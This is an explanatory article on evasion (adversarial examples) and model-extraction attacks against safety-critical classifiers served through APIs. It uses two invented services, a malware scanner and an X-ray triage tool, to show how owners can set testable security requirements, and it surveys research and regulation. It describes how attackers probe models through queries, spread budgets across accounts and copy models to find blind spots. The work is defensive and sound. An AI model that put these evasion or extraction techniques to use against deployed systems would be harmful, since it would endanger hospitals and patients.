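# Evasion and Model Extraction Against Safety-Critical Machine Learning Behind an API: Setting and Checking Security Requirements

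## What evasion and model extraction are, and what an API hides

Evasion and model extraction are two attacks on machine-learning models that outsiders can use only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts inputs and returns the model's answers. In evasion, an attacker submits an input crafted to make the deployed model misjudge it. In model extraction, an attacker queries the model and uses the answers to build a copy of it or to recover its parameters, the numbers set by training. Neither attack requires a break-in, because the attacker uses the API roughly as a paying customer does.

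Two invented services serve as examples. The first is a file scanner that protects hospital networks from malicious software. Anyone can sign up, and it has 20,000 accounts. Each query costs $0.001 and returns a label (malicious or harmless) and a score. The second is a chest X-ray triage service that moves urgent images up the radiologists' reading list at 40 contracted hospitals. Every image belongs to a patient record, and the public cannot send queries.

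Both services are safety-critical, which here means that an error can hurt people. If the scanner lets ransomware through, a hospital can lose its systems. If the triage service ranks a collapsed lung as routine, the patient waits longer for treatment. Because the term depends on the harm an error can do, the same scanner would not be safety-critical if it protected only someone's holiday photos.

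### From input to answer

An API runs other code before and after the model. The client sends a raw object, such as a file or an image. Preprocessing code turns it into a list of numbers, called features, such as the file's size and the system functions it uses, or the pixel values of the resized image. The model computes a score for each class from those features. Post-processing code then turns the scores into an answer, for instance by comparing the "malicious" score with a threshold, and the API returns that answer to the client.

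Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, write this chain as f(ex(M)), where M is the raw input, ex the feature extraction and f the model. Feature extraction usually maps many inputs to the same features, so two quite different files can give the model identical input. An attacker cares about the final decision and can exploit any part of the chain, whether a careless resizing step or a weak model. Below, f therefore stands for the whole chain from raw input to decision.

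### Evasion

Suppose an attacker has an input x that the service judges correctly, such as a ransomware file that the scanner labels malicious. Evasion is the search for an input x′ that meets two conditions:

- x′ still serves the attacker's purpose (the file still encrypts the hospital's disks when it runs);
- f(x′) is the wrong decision (the scanner labels it harmless).

Without the purpose condition, evasion would be trivial, since an empty file passes any scanner. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) expressed this condition as a cost a(x). A spammer's ideal message is the original sales pitch, and each changed word makes it a little less effective, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through. Research on images mostly uses the size of the change instead. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) defined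 the problem as finding the smallest change r, measured by its length ‖r‖₂, such that f(x + r) = l, where l is a wrong label the attacker chooses and every pixel of x + r stays within its valid range. The paper named the resulting inputs adversarial examples.

The size of the change is convenient to measure, but it is the wrong measure for many services. Nobody inspects the bytes of a program by eye, so someone attacking the scanner can append a megabyte of padding as long as the file still runs. Real attackers also often use crude methods, which an owner who worries only about invisible changes would miss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers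 identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation.

Ordinary error is the share of wrong answers on inputs that were not chosen to cause errors. Evasion depends on whether an input that causes an error exists and whether the attacker can find it. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* explains that such inputs tend to exist because a model learns only an approximation of the intended boundary between classes, and that the attacker looks for places where the two boundaries differ.

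The gap between the two quantities can be very large. One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.64% on ordinary test images. On its training images, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left the error rate at 0%, but crafted changes averaging only 0.058 raised it to 100%. These networks are tiny by present standards, but the same reasoning applies to larger ones. A random-noise test samples points near an input, whereas an attacker searches there for what *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls "intentionally worst-case perturbations". A low error rate, even under random noise, therefore puts no limit on the error rate an attacker can cause.

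### Extraction and its three targets

"Copying a model" can mean several things. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sort the attacks by what the copy has to match:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy labels correctly. The reference is the truth.
- Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree, right or wrong. The reference is the original, including its mistakes.
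- Functional equivalence means that the copy and the original give the same output on every possible input.

Ten invented test files show how far accuracy and fidelity can come apart.

| Files | Truth | Original scanner | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 5–6 | malicious | harmless | malicious | harmless |
| 7–8 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
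| 9 | harmless | malicious | harmless | malicious |
| 10 | harmless | harmless | malicious | harmless |
| Accuracy | | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Fidelity | | | 60% | 100% |

Copy A is the more accurate scanner, but it matches the original less closely than copy B does. Which copy an attacker would prefer depends on the motive, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants to sell a rival product without paying for the training should prefer copy A. Someone planning to get malware past the original needs copy B, because the original fails on files 5 and 6 and copy A does not reproduce those failures.

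A copy's fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original model's training images and repeatedly trained copies on the original's outputs. The copies matched the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of random pixels. They matched less well on the inputs where a reconnaissance attacker would want a match. So a requirement that caps a copy's fidelity has to name the inputs used to measure it.

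Functional equivalence is harder to verify, since no finite test set can establish it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time for every large network. Vassilev and colleagues cite this paper as showing that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard, which seems to be a misreading, because the theorem concerns only the check. Jagielski and colleagues also show that some networks would take an exponential number of queries to copy exactly, but their attack on small networks with a single hidden layer succeeded when the answers had very high numerical precision.

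### What an attacker can see

How hard either attack is depends heavily on what comes back from a query. Four levels cover most cases.

- With the full model, the attacker holds the weights and can compute gradients, which give, for each input value, how the score would move if that value changed slightly. Researchers call this the white-box setting. It turns evasion into a guided search.
- With score access, the API returns confidence values. The attacker can submit two nearly identical files, see which one scores lower, and continue from there. Jagielski and colleagues divide this level further, from the score of the top class alone up to the raw values for all classes.
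- With label-only access, the API returns just the final decision. Most small changes then have no visible effect, and the attacker learns something only when the label flips.
- With no visible answer, the attacker can send inputs but never sees the result, as when someone emails an infected attachment to a hospital whose mail system calls the scanner.

The last level is less safe than it sounds. Lowd and Meek imagine a spammer who opens a test account behind the target filter, sends messages to it and sees which ones arrive, which amounts to label-only access. Getting access to the invented scanner is even easier because sign-up is open, so the person sending attachments to a hospital can buy an account and read the scores directly.

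An API hides the model's weights, gradients and training data from the client, and gives the client no physical access to the hardware. Without that access, the client cannot measure the hardware's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which can expose a model's architecture and parameters. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks on models inside devices that the attacker can touch, where such measurements are possible.

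The exact weights are better protected, because answers alone cannot identify them. In the common type of network built from ReLU units (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), an engineer can double the weights and the bias going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing any answer. This does little to help the owner, because a copy that behaves identically is as useful to an attacker as the original.

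An API cannot hide the model's behaviour, because the service exists to give answers, and every answer is a data point about f. The task is usually public as well. A triage vendor has to tell hospitals which conditions its product looks for, and Joud and colleagues note that the task alone lets an attacker guess at the type of model and the kind of training data. Documentation can reveal more. Tramèr and colleagues found that prediction services listed the input features and their types, and that one of them also published each feature's range, mean and standard deviation. The response time is visible too, and might reveal that some files go through a second, slower check.

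### The four parts of an adversary model

The claim "the scanner resists evasion" is true or false only for a specified attacker. An adversary model describes that attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

The attacker's goal is the outcome that counts as success. Getting any malicious file past the detector is much easier than getting a particular piece of ransomware past it in working order. For extraction, the goal includes the kind of copy and how good it has to be.

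Knowledge covers what the attacker knows before the first query. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the task from knowledge of the deployed system, such as its architecture or a public model from which the developers started. They advise assuming that the attacker knows about as much about the task as the designer does. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range from full knowledge to almost none, and call everything in between gray-box. An attacker who knows the defences in place and designs the attack around them belongs near the full-knowledge end.

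Access covers which inputs the attacker can send and which of the four levels of answer the API returns. The budget is how many queries the attacker can make. For the scanner, $1,000 buys a million queries, unless the owner notices and closes the account first. Jagielski and colleagues count the query limit as part of access. Treating it separately is more practical for an owner, who can raise prices or tighten rate limits without changing what each answer reveals.

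For the X-ray service, the same four parts describe a very different situation. An outsider's query budget is zero. An employee of a contracted hospital can send images, but each one needs a patient record, so sending a million is infeasible and even a few hundred unusual images might attract attention.

### History and scope

The field began with spam. Work from 2004 computed a spammer's best strategy assuming the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in 2005 and asked what an attacker could learn from queries alone. Their attacker wanted only a low-cost message that got through, not a perfect model of the filter. In over half of the runs that found a starting point, their algorithm came within 17% of the lowest possible cost. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep neural networks and showed that those made for one network often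 fooled others trained separately. Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first extraction attacks on commercial prediction APIs in 2016, against models they had placed there themselves. The vocabulary has been fairly stable since 2019, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same three targets. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still defines extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, and lists making adversarial inputs among its uses.

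Direct theft of the model's weights and poisoning are outside the scope here. An attacker who breaks into the server and downloads the weights doesn't need queries, and conventional computer security protects against that. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack on training, whereas evasion and extraction target a model already in service. However, if a service retrains on what its customers submit, attackers can poison the training data through the API. Vassilev and colleagues describe such an incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, where attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. An owner who retrains this way needs separate requirements for poisoning.

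## Turning possible harm into testable security requirements

A security requirement is a testable statement of what a named adversary with a stated budget must not achieve. The outcomes to prevent depend on who would get hurt, so an owner starts with the decisions the service drives before considering the model.

### The two services in full

The invented figures below are round enough to keep the arithmetic easy.

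The file scanner checks email attachments, downloads and files on shared drives. Hospital networks are its main customers, but IT firms, researchers and private individuals hold many of the 20,000 accounts. Each day, the accounts send about 10 million files in total, or 500 per account, and bring in $10,000. Almost all of these files are harmless. A hospital's mail server automatically delivers files labelled harmless and holds back those labelled malicious. If the scanner misses a malicious file, the hospital still has antivirus software on its computers and a nightly backup.

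The X-ray service receives about 150 chest images a day from each of its 40 hospitals, or about 6,000 in all. For each image, the API returns a priority (urgent or routine) but no score. Radiologists read urgent images within 30 minutes and routine ones within 24 hours. Because they eventually read every image, a wrong priority can delay a diagnosis but never replaces it. Hospitals pay an annual fee rather than paying per query.

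### From decisions to harms

The owner answers four questions about each service:

1. Which decisions does the model's answer drive?
2. What harm does each kind of error do?
3. Who would gain from causing that error on purpose?
4. What stands between the model's answer and the harm?

| Decision | Error | Harm | Who might gain | What stands in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a file or hold it back | Malicious file labelled harmless | Ransomware runs and the hospital loses its systems | An extortionist | Antivirus software, staff who don't open the file, backups |
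| Deliver a file or hold it back | Harmless file labelled malicious | A referral letter arrives late | Someone who wants hospitals to switch the scanner off | Staff who can release the file |
| Read an image within 30 minutes or within 24 hours | Urgent image ranked routine | A patient with a collapsed lung waits | Someone who wants to harm the patient or blackmail the hospital | A doctor at the bedside who phones the radiologist |
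| Read an image within 30 minutes or within 24 hours | Routine image ranked urgent | Other urgent patients wait longer | A clinician who wants one patient seen sooner | A radiologist who notices and moves on |

The third question separates security from ordinary reliability. If nobody gains from an error, normal accuracy testing can deal with it. The answer can be surprising. In the last row, the most likely attacker is a well-meaning clinician who has found that cropping the image a certain way moves it up the list.

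Medical device makers already do something close to this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) quotes a 1996 rule on risk analysis. Under that rule, manufacturers are to identify hazards in normal and fault conditions, calculate the risks and reduce any that are unacceptable. An attack fits neither condition well. The attacker chooses the input and the timing, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones.

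Owners tend to answer the fourth question too generously. They may say that a radiologist checks everything, but the check only helps the patient with the collapsed lung if it happens soon enough. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard on AI security, requires developers or operators to build, verify and maintain technical measures that support human oversight where that oversight serves as a risk control. For the X-ray service, this could be a clock next to each unread image. The FDA also warns that people are less likely to notice a change in a device's performance when the process is highly automated. This applies to the scanner, because nobody looks at a file between the time it is labelled and the time it reaches the inbox.

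### Four requirements that owners often merge

"The model must be secure" can mean at least four things:

- Its decisions stay correct under attack.
- Nobody copies the model for its commercial value.
- The model stays secret, because secrecy protects its decisions.
- The service stays usable and affordable for honest clients.

Merging them leads to remedies that solve the wrong problem. For example, the FDA describes watermarking as embedding hidden marks in a model to prove who owns it. A watermark may help the scanner's owner in court against a rival who sells a copy, but it doesn't stop an extortionist from privately using a copy to prepare ransomware.

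Secrecy is only a means of keeping the model's decisions correct, and it doesn't always help. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, lists protection against model theft among the defences against crafted inputs, because many such attacks become "dramatically easier" once the attacker can access the model's attributes. It makes an exception for publicly available models, and adds that limiting access and output may not help if the attacker can work with the same or a similar model from elsewhere. So before writing a secrecy requirement, the owner should ask what an attacker could download or train without using the API. An owner who can show that decisions stay correct even when an attacker has the weights doesn't need secrecy for this purpose.

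The list includes honest clients because the other three requirements would be trivial to meet without them. A scanner that labels every file malicious lets no ransomware through, and switching off an API stops anyone from copying the model through it. Real defences can also make a service worse for honest clients, though less severely. For example, the FDA suggests adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) as a defence against evasion, but asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the possible loss of accuracy.

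### Why theft and reconnaissance need different measures

The previous section compared two copies of a scanner on ten invented test files. Copy A had 90% accuracy and 60% fidelity, while copy B had 70% accuracy and 100% fidelity. If the owner's only requirement were "no copy shall exceed 80% accuracy", copy B would pass even though it misses the same two malicious files as the original scanner. If the only requirement were "no copy shall exceed 80% fidelity", copy A would pass even though it is the better product.

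The problem is harder to see with realistic models, because accuracy and fidelity are both high. Suppose the scanner and a copy each label 99% of ordinary files correctly. With only two possible labels, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen on at most 2% of the files. The copy's fidelity is therefore at least 98%, whatever the attacker did. The two models share no mistakes at 98% fidelity and all of them at 100%. At 98%, the attacker can't use the copy's mistakes to tell which ordinary files the scanner misses. Everything that matters to a reconnaissance attacker on these files falls within those two percentage points, so an owner looking at overall fidelity would hardly notice it.

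A secrecy requirement should therefore measure fidelity on the files that matter, which for the scanner are malicious files that someone has altered to get past it. The scanner should catch half of the altered files in the test set and miss the other half, so that a useless copy that labels everything harmless scores 50%, the same as guessing. If the test set contained only files the scanner missed, that copy would score 100%.

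A requirement about commercial copying should measure how much the API's answers improve the accuracy of a rival's scanner over what the rival could achieve without them. A rival can train a scanner on public malware collections without querying the API. The API's answers add one percentage point if they raise that scanner's accuracy from 95% to 96%, but sixteen if they raise it from 80% to 96%. A cap on the copy's accuracy alone would not distinguish between these cases. The rival also has little reason to copy if labelling the same number of files independently is cheaper.

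### A template

One sentence can hold everything that a tester needs:

> An adversary with this knowledge and access, using at most this many queries, accounts, dollars and days, shall not achieve this result with probability above p, while honest clients bear at most this burden.

The knowledge, access, budget and result come from the adversary model. The template splits the budget into four parts because an attacker can run out of any one first. A million queries to the scanner cost $1,000 in fees, but if the owner limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, the queries take 1,000 account-days, such as 100 accounts for ten days or ten accounts for 100 days. The dollar figure should cover accounts, computers and skilled labour as well as fees.

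The requirement should state whether the probability p applies to each file or to the attacker's whole campaign. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting any one altered file past the scanner and tries 100 files. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Only a per-campaign limit caps the attacker's chance of success over the whole budget. A test can only estimate p from a limited number of trial attacks, so the owner should also set the confidence level the test must meet.

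A value for p can come from the harm that the owner is prepared to tolerate. Let T be the tolerable number of harmful events a year, N the expected number of attack campaigns a year, and q the probability that all the other barriers fail once the model has failed. The expected number of harmful events is N × p × q, which gives

p ≤ T / (N × q).

Suppose the scanner's owner tolerates one hospital outage in 20 years (T = 0.05), expects ten serious campaigns a year (N = 10) and believes that antivirus software and careful staff stop nine out of ten files that the scanner misses (q = 0.1). Then p can be at most 5%. All three inputs are rough, but q is the most doubtful, because an attacker who has spent a month getting a file past the scanner has probably also tested it against common antivirus software. If the other barriers stop only half of such files, p can be at most 1%.

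### Requirements for the file scanner

The first requirement protects the decision to deliver a file or hold it back.

> F1. An adversary who knows the scanner's features and defences but not its weights, and who sees its labels and scores, shall have at most a 5% chance of producing a working version of a given ransomware program that the scanner labels harmless. The adversary may use at most 1,000,000 queries, 100 accounts, $10,000 and 30 days. The scanner shall meet this requirement while holding back at most one in 10,000 harmless files.

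"A given ransomware program" means that the tester draws the program from an agreed set that the scanner catches when unaltered. Without that phrase, an attacker could succeed by finding old malware that the scanner has always missed. "Working" means that someone runs the altered file on an isolated computer and checks that it still encrypts the disk. At 10 million files a day, the limit on false alarms allows about 1,000 wrongly held files a day, or one per account every 20 days.

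The F1 budget of a million queries, spread over 100 accounts and 30 days, comes to 333 queries per account per day, which is less than the average customer sends. A daily per-account limit high enough for ordinary customers therefore wouldn't stop this attacker.

> F2. The adversary has public malware collections but not the scanner's training data, and sees labels and scores. Using at most 5,000,000 queries, 500 accounts, $20,000 and 90 days, the adversary shall have at most a 10% probability of training a copy that is more than 2 percentage points more accurate on the following month's files than the best model the adversary could train without the queries. The scanner shall meet this limit while still returning scores to honest clients.

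F2 addresses commercial copying. It uses the following month's files because malware changes quickly and customers pay for a scanner that keeps up. The value of p is looser than in F1 because a breach costs the owner money but puts no patient at risk. The API still returns scores because some honest clients use them to decide which files to inspect first. If the owner later finds that F2 cannot be met while the API returns scores, they will have to relax F2 or remove the scores.

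> F3. The adversary of F1, with the same budget, shall have at most a 5% chance of building a copy whose fidelity exceeds 70% on altered malicious files, half of which the scanner catches and half of which it misses. Meeting this requirement shall burden honest clients no more than F1 allows.

F3 is needed because F1 covers an attacker who builds a copy of the model on the way to a working file, but doesn't count later uses of that copy. The attacker can use it again six months later with a fresh budget, or sell it to people who could never have built one. The 70% limit is a placeholder until the owner has measured how much a copy at that level helps an attacker, and it should drop if a worse copy is good enough.

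### Requirements for the X-ray service

An outsider cannot send queries here, so the plausible adversary works at one of the hospitals.

> X1. The attacker is an employee of one hospital who has the product documentation and a chest X-ray model trained on public images, and who sees the priority the service gives each image. The attacker can use at most 200 images, one account, $5,000 and 90 days. Within these limits, the probability that the attacker gets the service to rank as routine an image in which a radiologist would still recognise a collapsed lung shall be at most 1%. The service shall meet this requirement while marking at most 10% of non-urgent images as urgent.

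The 200 images are about 1.5% of what the hospital sends in 90 days, few enough to go unnoticed. The radiologist's judgement serves the same purpose as "working" in F1, because someone would retake an image that was too distorted to read.

Under X1, the attacker has a model trained elsewhere. This assumption is deliberate and lets the owner leave out a secrecy requirement, at least until a test shows that a copy of this particular model would help the attacker much more than the one trained elsewhere. X1 also excludes an intruder who has taken over the hospital's image archive, who can delete images or swap two patients' pictures without needing an adversarial example. The right protection against that intruder is a check that each image arrives exactly as the X-ray machine produced it. The FDA lists authenticity, which includes integrity, among the security objectives that may apply to medical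 devices.

> X2. This requirement covers a hospital that cooperates with a rival vendor and sends only its ordinary images, using at most 55,000 images, one account, $100,000 and one year. The probability that it obtains a copy more than 1 percentage point more accurate than a model trained on the same images and the hospital's own radiology reports shall not exceed 10%. This limit shall hold while every hospital is allowed to keep the priorities in its patient records.

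This requirement is probably easy to meet. The hospital already has the radiologists' reports, which are better labels than the service's priorities, so it would gain little from copying. The requirement is still worth writing down so that the owner knows not to spend much on preventing copying. A contract clause may be more effective than any technical measure.

> X3. An adversary with one hospital's stolen login, sending any number of queries for one day at any cost, shall have at most a 1% chance of delaying the prioritization of another hospital's image by more than ten minutes. The owner shall meet this requirement without cutting off any hospital before phoning it.

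X3 protects the honest clients directly. The scanner's owner can suspend a suspicious account and apologise later, unless the account belongs to a hospital. When the X-ray service suspends a hospital, about 150 patients a day go back to having their X-rays read in order of arrival, so a mistaken suspension could do the harm the attacker wanted.

### Why "the model shall be robust" fails

Many specifications require a model to be "robust", but the word covers two different properties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial or natural robustness, which often concerns distribution shift, where inputs drift away from the training data without anyone intending it. One engineer might test the X-ray service with images from a new brand of machine, while another might hire someone to craft images that fool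 it. Both would be testing robustness, but a good result on the first test is very weak evidence of a good result on the second, just as surviving random noise is weak evidence that a model will survive crafted changes.

"Robust against adversarial examples" is only slightly better. It specifies no budget for the attack, so the result depends on when the tester stops. Nearly every model will pass a test of ten queries, but someone with unlimited queries and time will find an error in nearly every model. A vendor can also run the attack first and then set the standard to match the result.

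The sentence also doesn't define success. A tester who allows only tiny changes might pass a scanner that can be defeated by padding. It doesn't mention honest clients either, so a scanner that labels everything malicious would count as perfectly robust.

### What laws and standards ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act are law, while the ETSI standard, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and the FDA's draft guidance are advisory. Article 15 and the three advisory texts set no numerical threshold for evasion or extraction.

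Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires measures that, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks".

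Paragraph 5 clearly covers evasion, so an owner would need statements like F1 and X1 to argue that a level of protection is appropriate. Its coverage of extraction is less certain, because "confidentiality attacks" is the only phrase that plausibly includes copying a model through its answers. The duty also concerns "unauthorised third parties", whereas a scanner customer has permission to send files. A sensible reading is that this permission doesn't extend to files crafted to defeat the scanner, since otherwise naming adversarial examples would achieve little for any service with open sign-up. Nothing in the article aims to protect the owner's commercial interest, so F2 and X2 are left to the owner.

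Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. It requires accuracy levels and metrics to be declared in the instructions for use, but the provider chooses the values. The European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which might supply common figures. Until then, compliance checks can focus on whether documents exist. *Article 15*, a guide to the article from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. The answer can be yes even if those reports show many successful attacks.

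These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date most likely applies to the X-ray service. The Act also treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity, so the scanner may fall outside the legal category even if it is safety-critical in the ordinary sense.

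ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted its standard on 8 December 2025 as part of the series *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard binds only those who commit to it, for example in a contract. The Estonian standards catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation in connection with it.

Several of its provisions apply directly to an API. Developers who offer one to outside customers "shall" apply controls against attacks through it, and the standard's example is limiting the access rate to make reverse engineering harder. They "should" also evaluate whether users can reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model from its outputs. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators also have to log what users do, which an owner needs anyway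 to count a suspected attacker's queries.

The central provision of the ETSI standard requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Like "the model shall be robust", that wording alone gives a certifier little basis for failing anyone. ETSI leaves the missing numbers to the operator, who applies controls in line with the organisation's risk tolerance, and acknowledges that some risk remains after every control. Developers who cannot resolve a threat have to tell the operators, who have to tell the end-users. In the scanner example, a hospital would learn which version of F1 the vendor could not meet.

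The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, provides terms for the knowledge, access and result in the template. It classifies attacks and mitigations but imposes no duties. The ETSI standard still refers to the 2023 edition, so an owner who uses both documents should state which edition a term comes from.

In the United States the X-ray service would probably count as a "cyber device", roughly a medical device with software that can connect to the internet, and section 524B would require its maker to address cybersecurity. The FDA's draft is meant to help manufacturers do this, but in mid-July 2026 the agency's website still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". Two other FDA documents are easy to confuse with it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers planned changes to AI devices, is final guidance. The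 discussion paper on generative AI devices that the FDA (2026) issued on 18 August is only a request for comments.

The draft lists model evasion and model stealing as risks. It lists penetration testing and fuzz testing, which sends software large amounts of malformed input, as the minimum testing. Fuzz testing would find an X-ray file that crashes the service. It would probably miss the image in X1, which is well-formed and differs from a normal one only in its pixel values. Whether a penetration test finds that image depends on whether someone has told the testers to look for it.

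Elsewhere in the same draft, the FDA asks manufacturers studying a device's clinical performance to fix the criteria for success and failure in advance, justify them clinically and report every performance estimate with a confidence interval. In the cybersecurity section, it asks only for an explanation of how the testing suits the risks. A manufacturer can still hold its attack tests to the clinical standard, writing down and justifying the 1% in X1 before testing any crafted images.

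## Choosing the adversary each requirement must withstand

F1, the evasion requirement for the file scanner, allows the attacker a million queries, while X1, its counterpart for the X-ray service, allows 200 images. An owner who guesses these numbers may defend against attackers the system will never face, or rely on a test that is weaker than a real attack. Most of an adversary model follows from facts the owner can look up: who can open an account, what the API returns, what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, and which simpler methods would achieve the same goal.

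### Reading the adversary off the service

The sign-up rules determine who has access, so F1 covers strangers and X1 covers a hospital employee. Because one person can open several scanner accounts, F1 covers an attacker who has 100 of them.

The owner can easily list what the API's answer contains, but also has to look for other places where the answer becomes visible. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry practitioners, describes a commercial phishing detector that never shows its results to the people who build phishing pages. They could still subscribe to the vendor's security product, open their own page and wait to see whether the product eventually blocks it.

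Each failed attempt costs the attacker the fee plus the price of a new account multiplied by the chance of losing the current one. The scanner's fee is $0.001. Suppose the owner starts closing any account that has sent 100 files labelled malicious, and a replacement account costs $2. Each failed attempt then costs $0.001 + $2/100 = $0.021. The attacker in F1 would use up all 100 accounts after 10,000 failed attempts, with about $9,800 of the $10,000 unspent. A real attacker would spend that money on more accounts, enough for about 476,000 attempts in all. So an owner who introduces such a rule also has to raise the account limit in F1, or the requirement will assume an attacker who stops with most of the budget unspent.

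A failed attempt at the X-ray service is free, but it leaves a strange image in a named patient's record under the employee's login. The risk of losing a job or being prosecuted probably limits this attacker more than the $5,000 in X1 does.

An attacker may be less likely to attempt an elaborate attack while a simpler method achieves the same goal. For example, an employee who wants a collapsed lung to go unnoticed might be able to delete the image. If the hospital then restricts who can delete images, the employee has more reason to craft one that evades the model. The owner should record which simpler methods they assumed were available when choosing an adversary, so that somebody reconsiders the choice when one of them is blocked.

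The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify, partly because researchers use the standard terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues compared papers on evasion and found "black-box" applied both to an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no similar data, and to one who already holds trained models for the same task. They recommend dropping the term and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each system component is perfect, limited or zero. In F1, the attacker has perfect knowledge of the features and defences and zero knowledge of the weights. F1 omits the training data. The owner should add that the attacker has limited knowledge of it, because it probably overlaps with public malware collections.

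### What outsiders can reach in practice

Owners know their own access rules, but published attacks often assume different ones. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference with an anonymous survey of people who work directly with AI models or their data. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered some or all of the 43 questions, and those with several projects described just one. About 15% worked in healthcare and 14% in cybersecurity.

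Third parties could query the model and see its outputs in 32.8% of cases. In 25.1%, they had no access to the training data, queries, weights or outputs. In another 7.4%, they could submit queries but not see the results. Evasion without the weights was possible for 34.6% of the models and evasion with the weights for 4.1%.

The share of participants who skipped at least one of the four access questions is also 25.1%, by coincidence. If their projects resemble those of the other participants, about 44% of models accept queries and show outputs, and about a third give no access.

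Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a third party could make over the whole time the model was available. They compared the replies with the query counts in two published reviews of attacks.

| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners | Evasion papers (no weights) | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
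| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |
| No reply | 19.1% | | |

Most services in the sample allowed no queries, a handful, or an unlimited number, while most papers studied attacks that need a number in between. An attack that needs 100 queries still works against any service that allows more, which is about 29% of the sample. But an owner who reads that an attack succeeds 90% of the time should check how many queries it used before worrying. An attack that needs 5,000 queries is barely relevant to X1, while F1 has to account for nearly every attack in the literature.

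Query limits are also easy to change, and Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on a setting that someone can change later. Their question concerned "a third party", so the answers may understate what an attacker with several accounts can do.

The survey has other limits. Grosse and colleagues did not ask whether the API returns scores or only labels, because test participants found such questions too specific. Respondents reported on their own systems and could describe only the channels they knew about. More than three quarters of their employers had headquarters in Europe or North America. The replies are over three years old, and access rules may have changed considerably since. The survey is best read as evidence that published query budgets are a poor guide to any particular service, not as an estimate of how likely an attack is.

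### How attackers have behaved

Apruzzese and colleagues looked at attackers rather than access rules, through three case studies.

Their study of Facebook's spam filter describes four layers. The first looks for bots and scripts, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the last analyses the content, using the deep learning models that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four. Someone who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may draw different responses on different days. That makes it very hard to improve an attack one query at a time.

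This offers the scanner's owner little reassurance, because customers pay to send files automatically and a layer that blocks scripts would block them too. The attacker in F1 sends no more files per account than an ordinary customer and gets a score back for each. The X-ray service has more in common with Facebook, because each image arrives through a known hospital and is linked to a patient.

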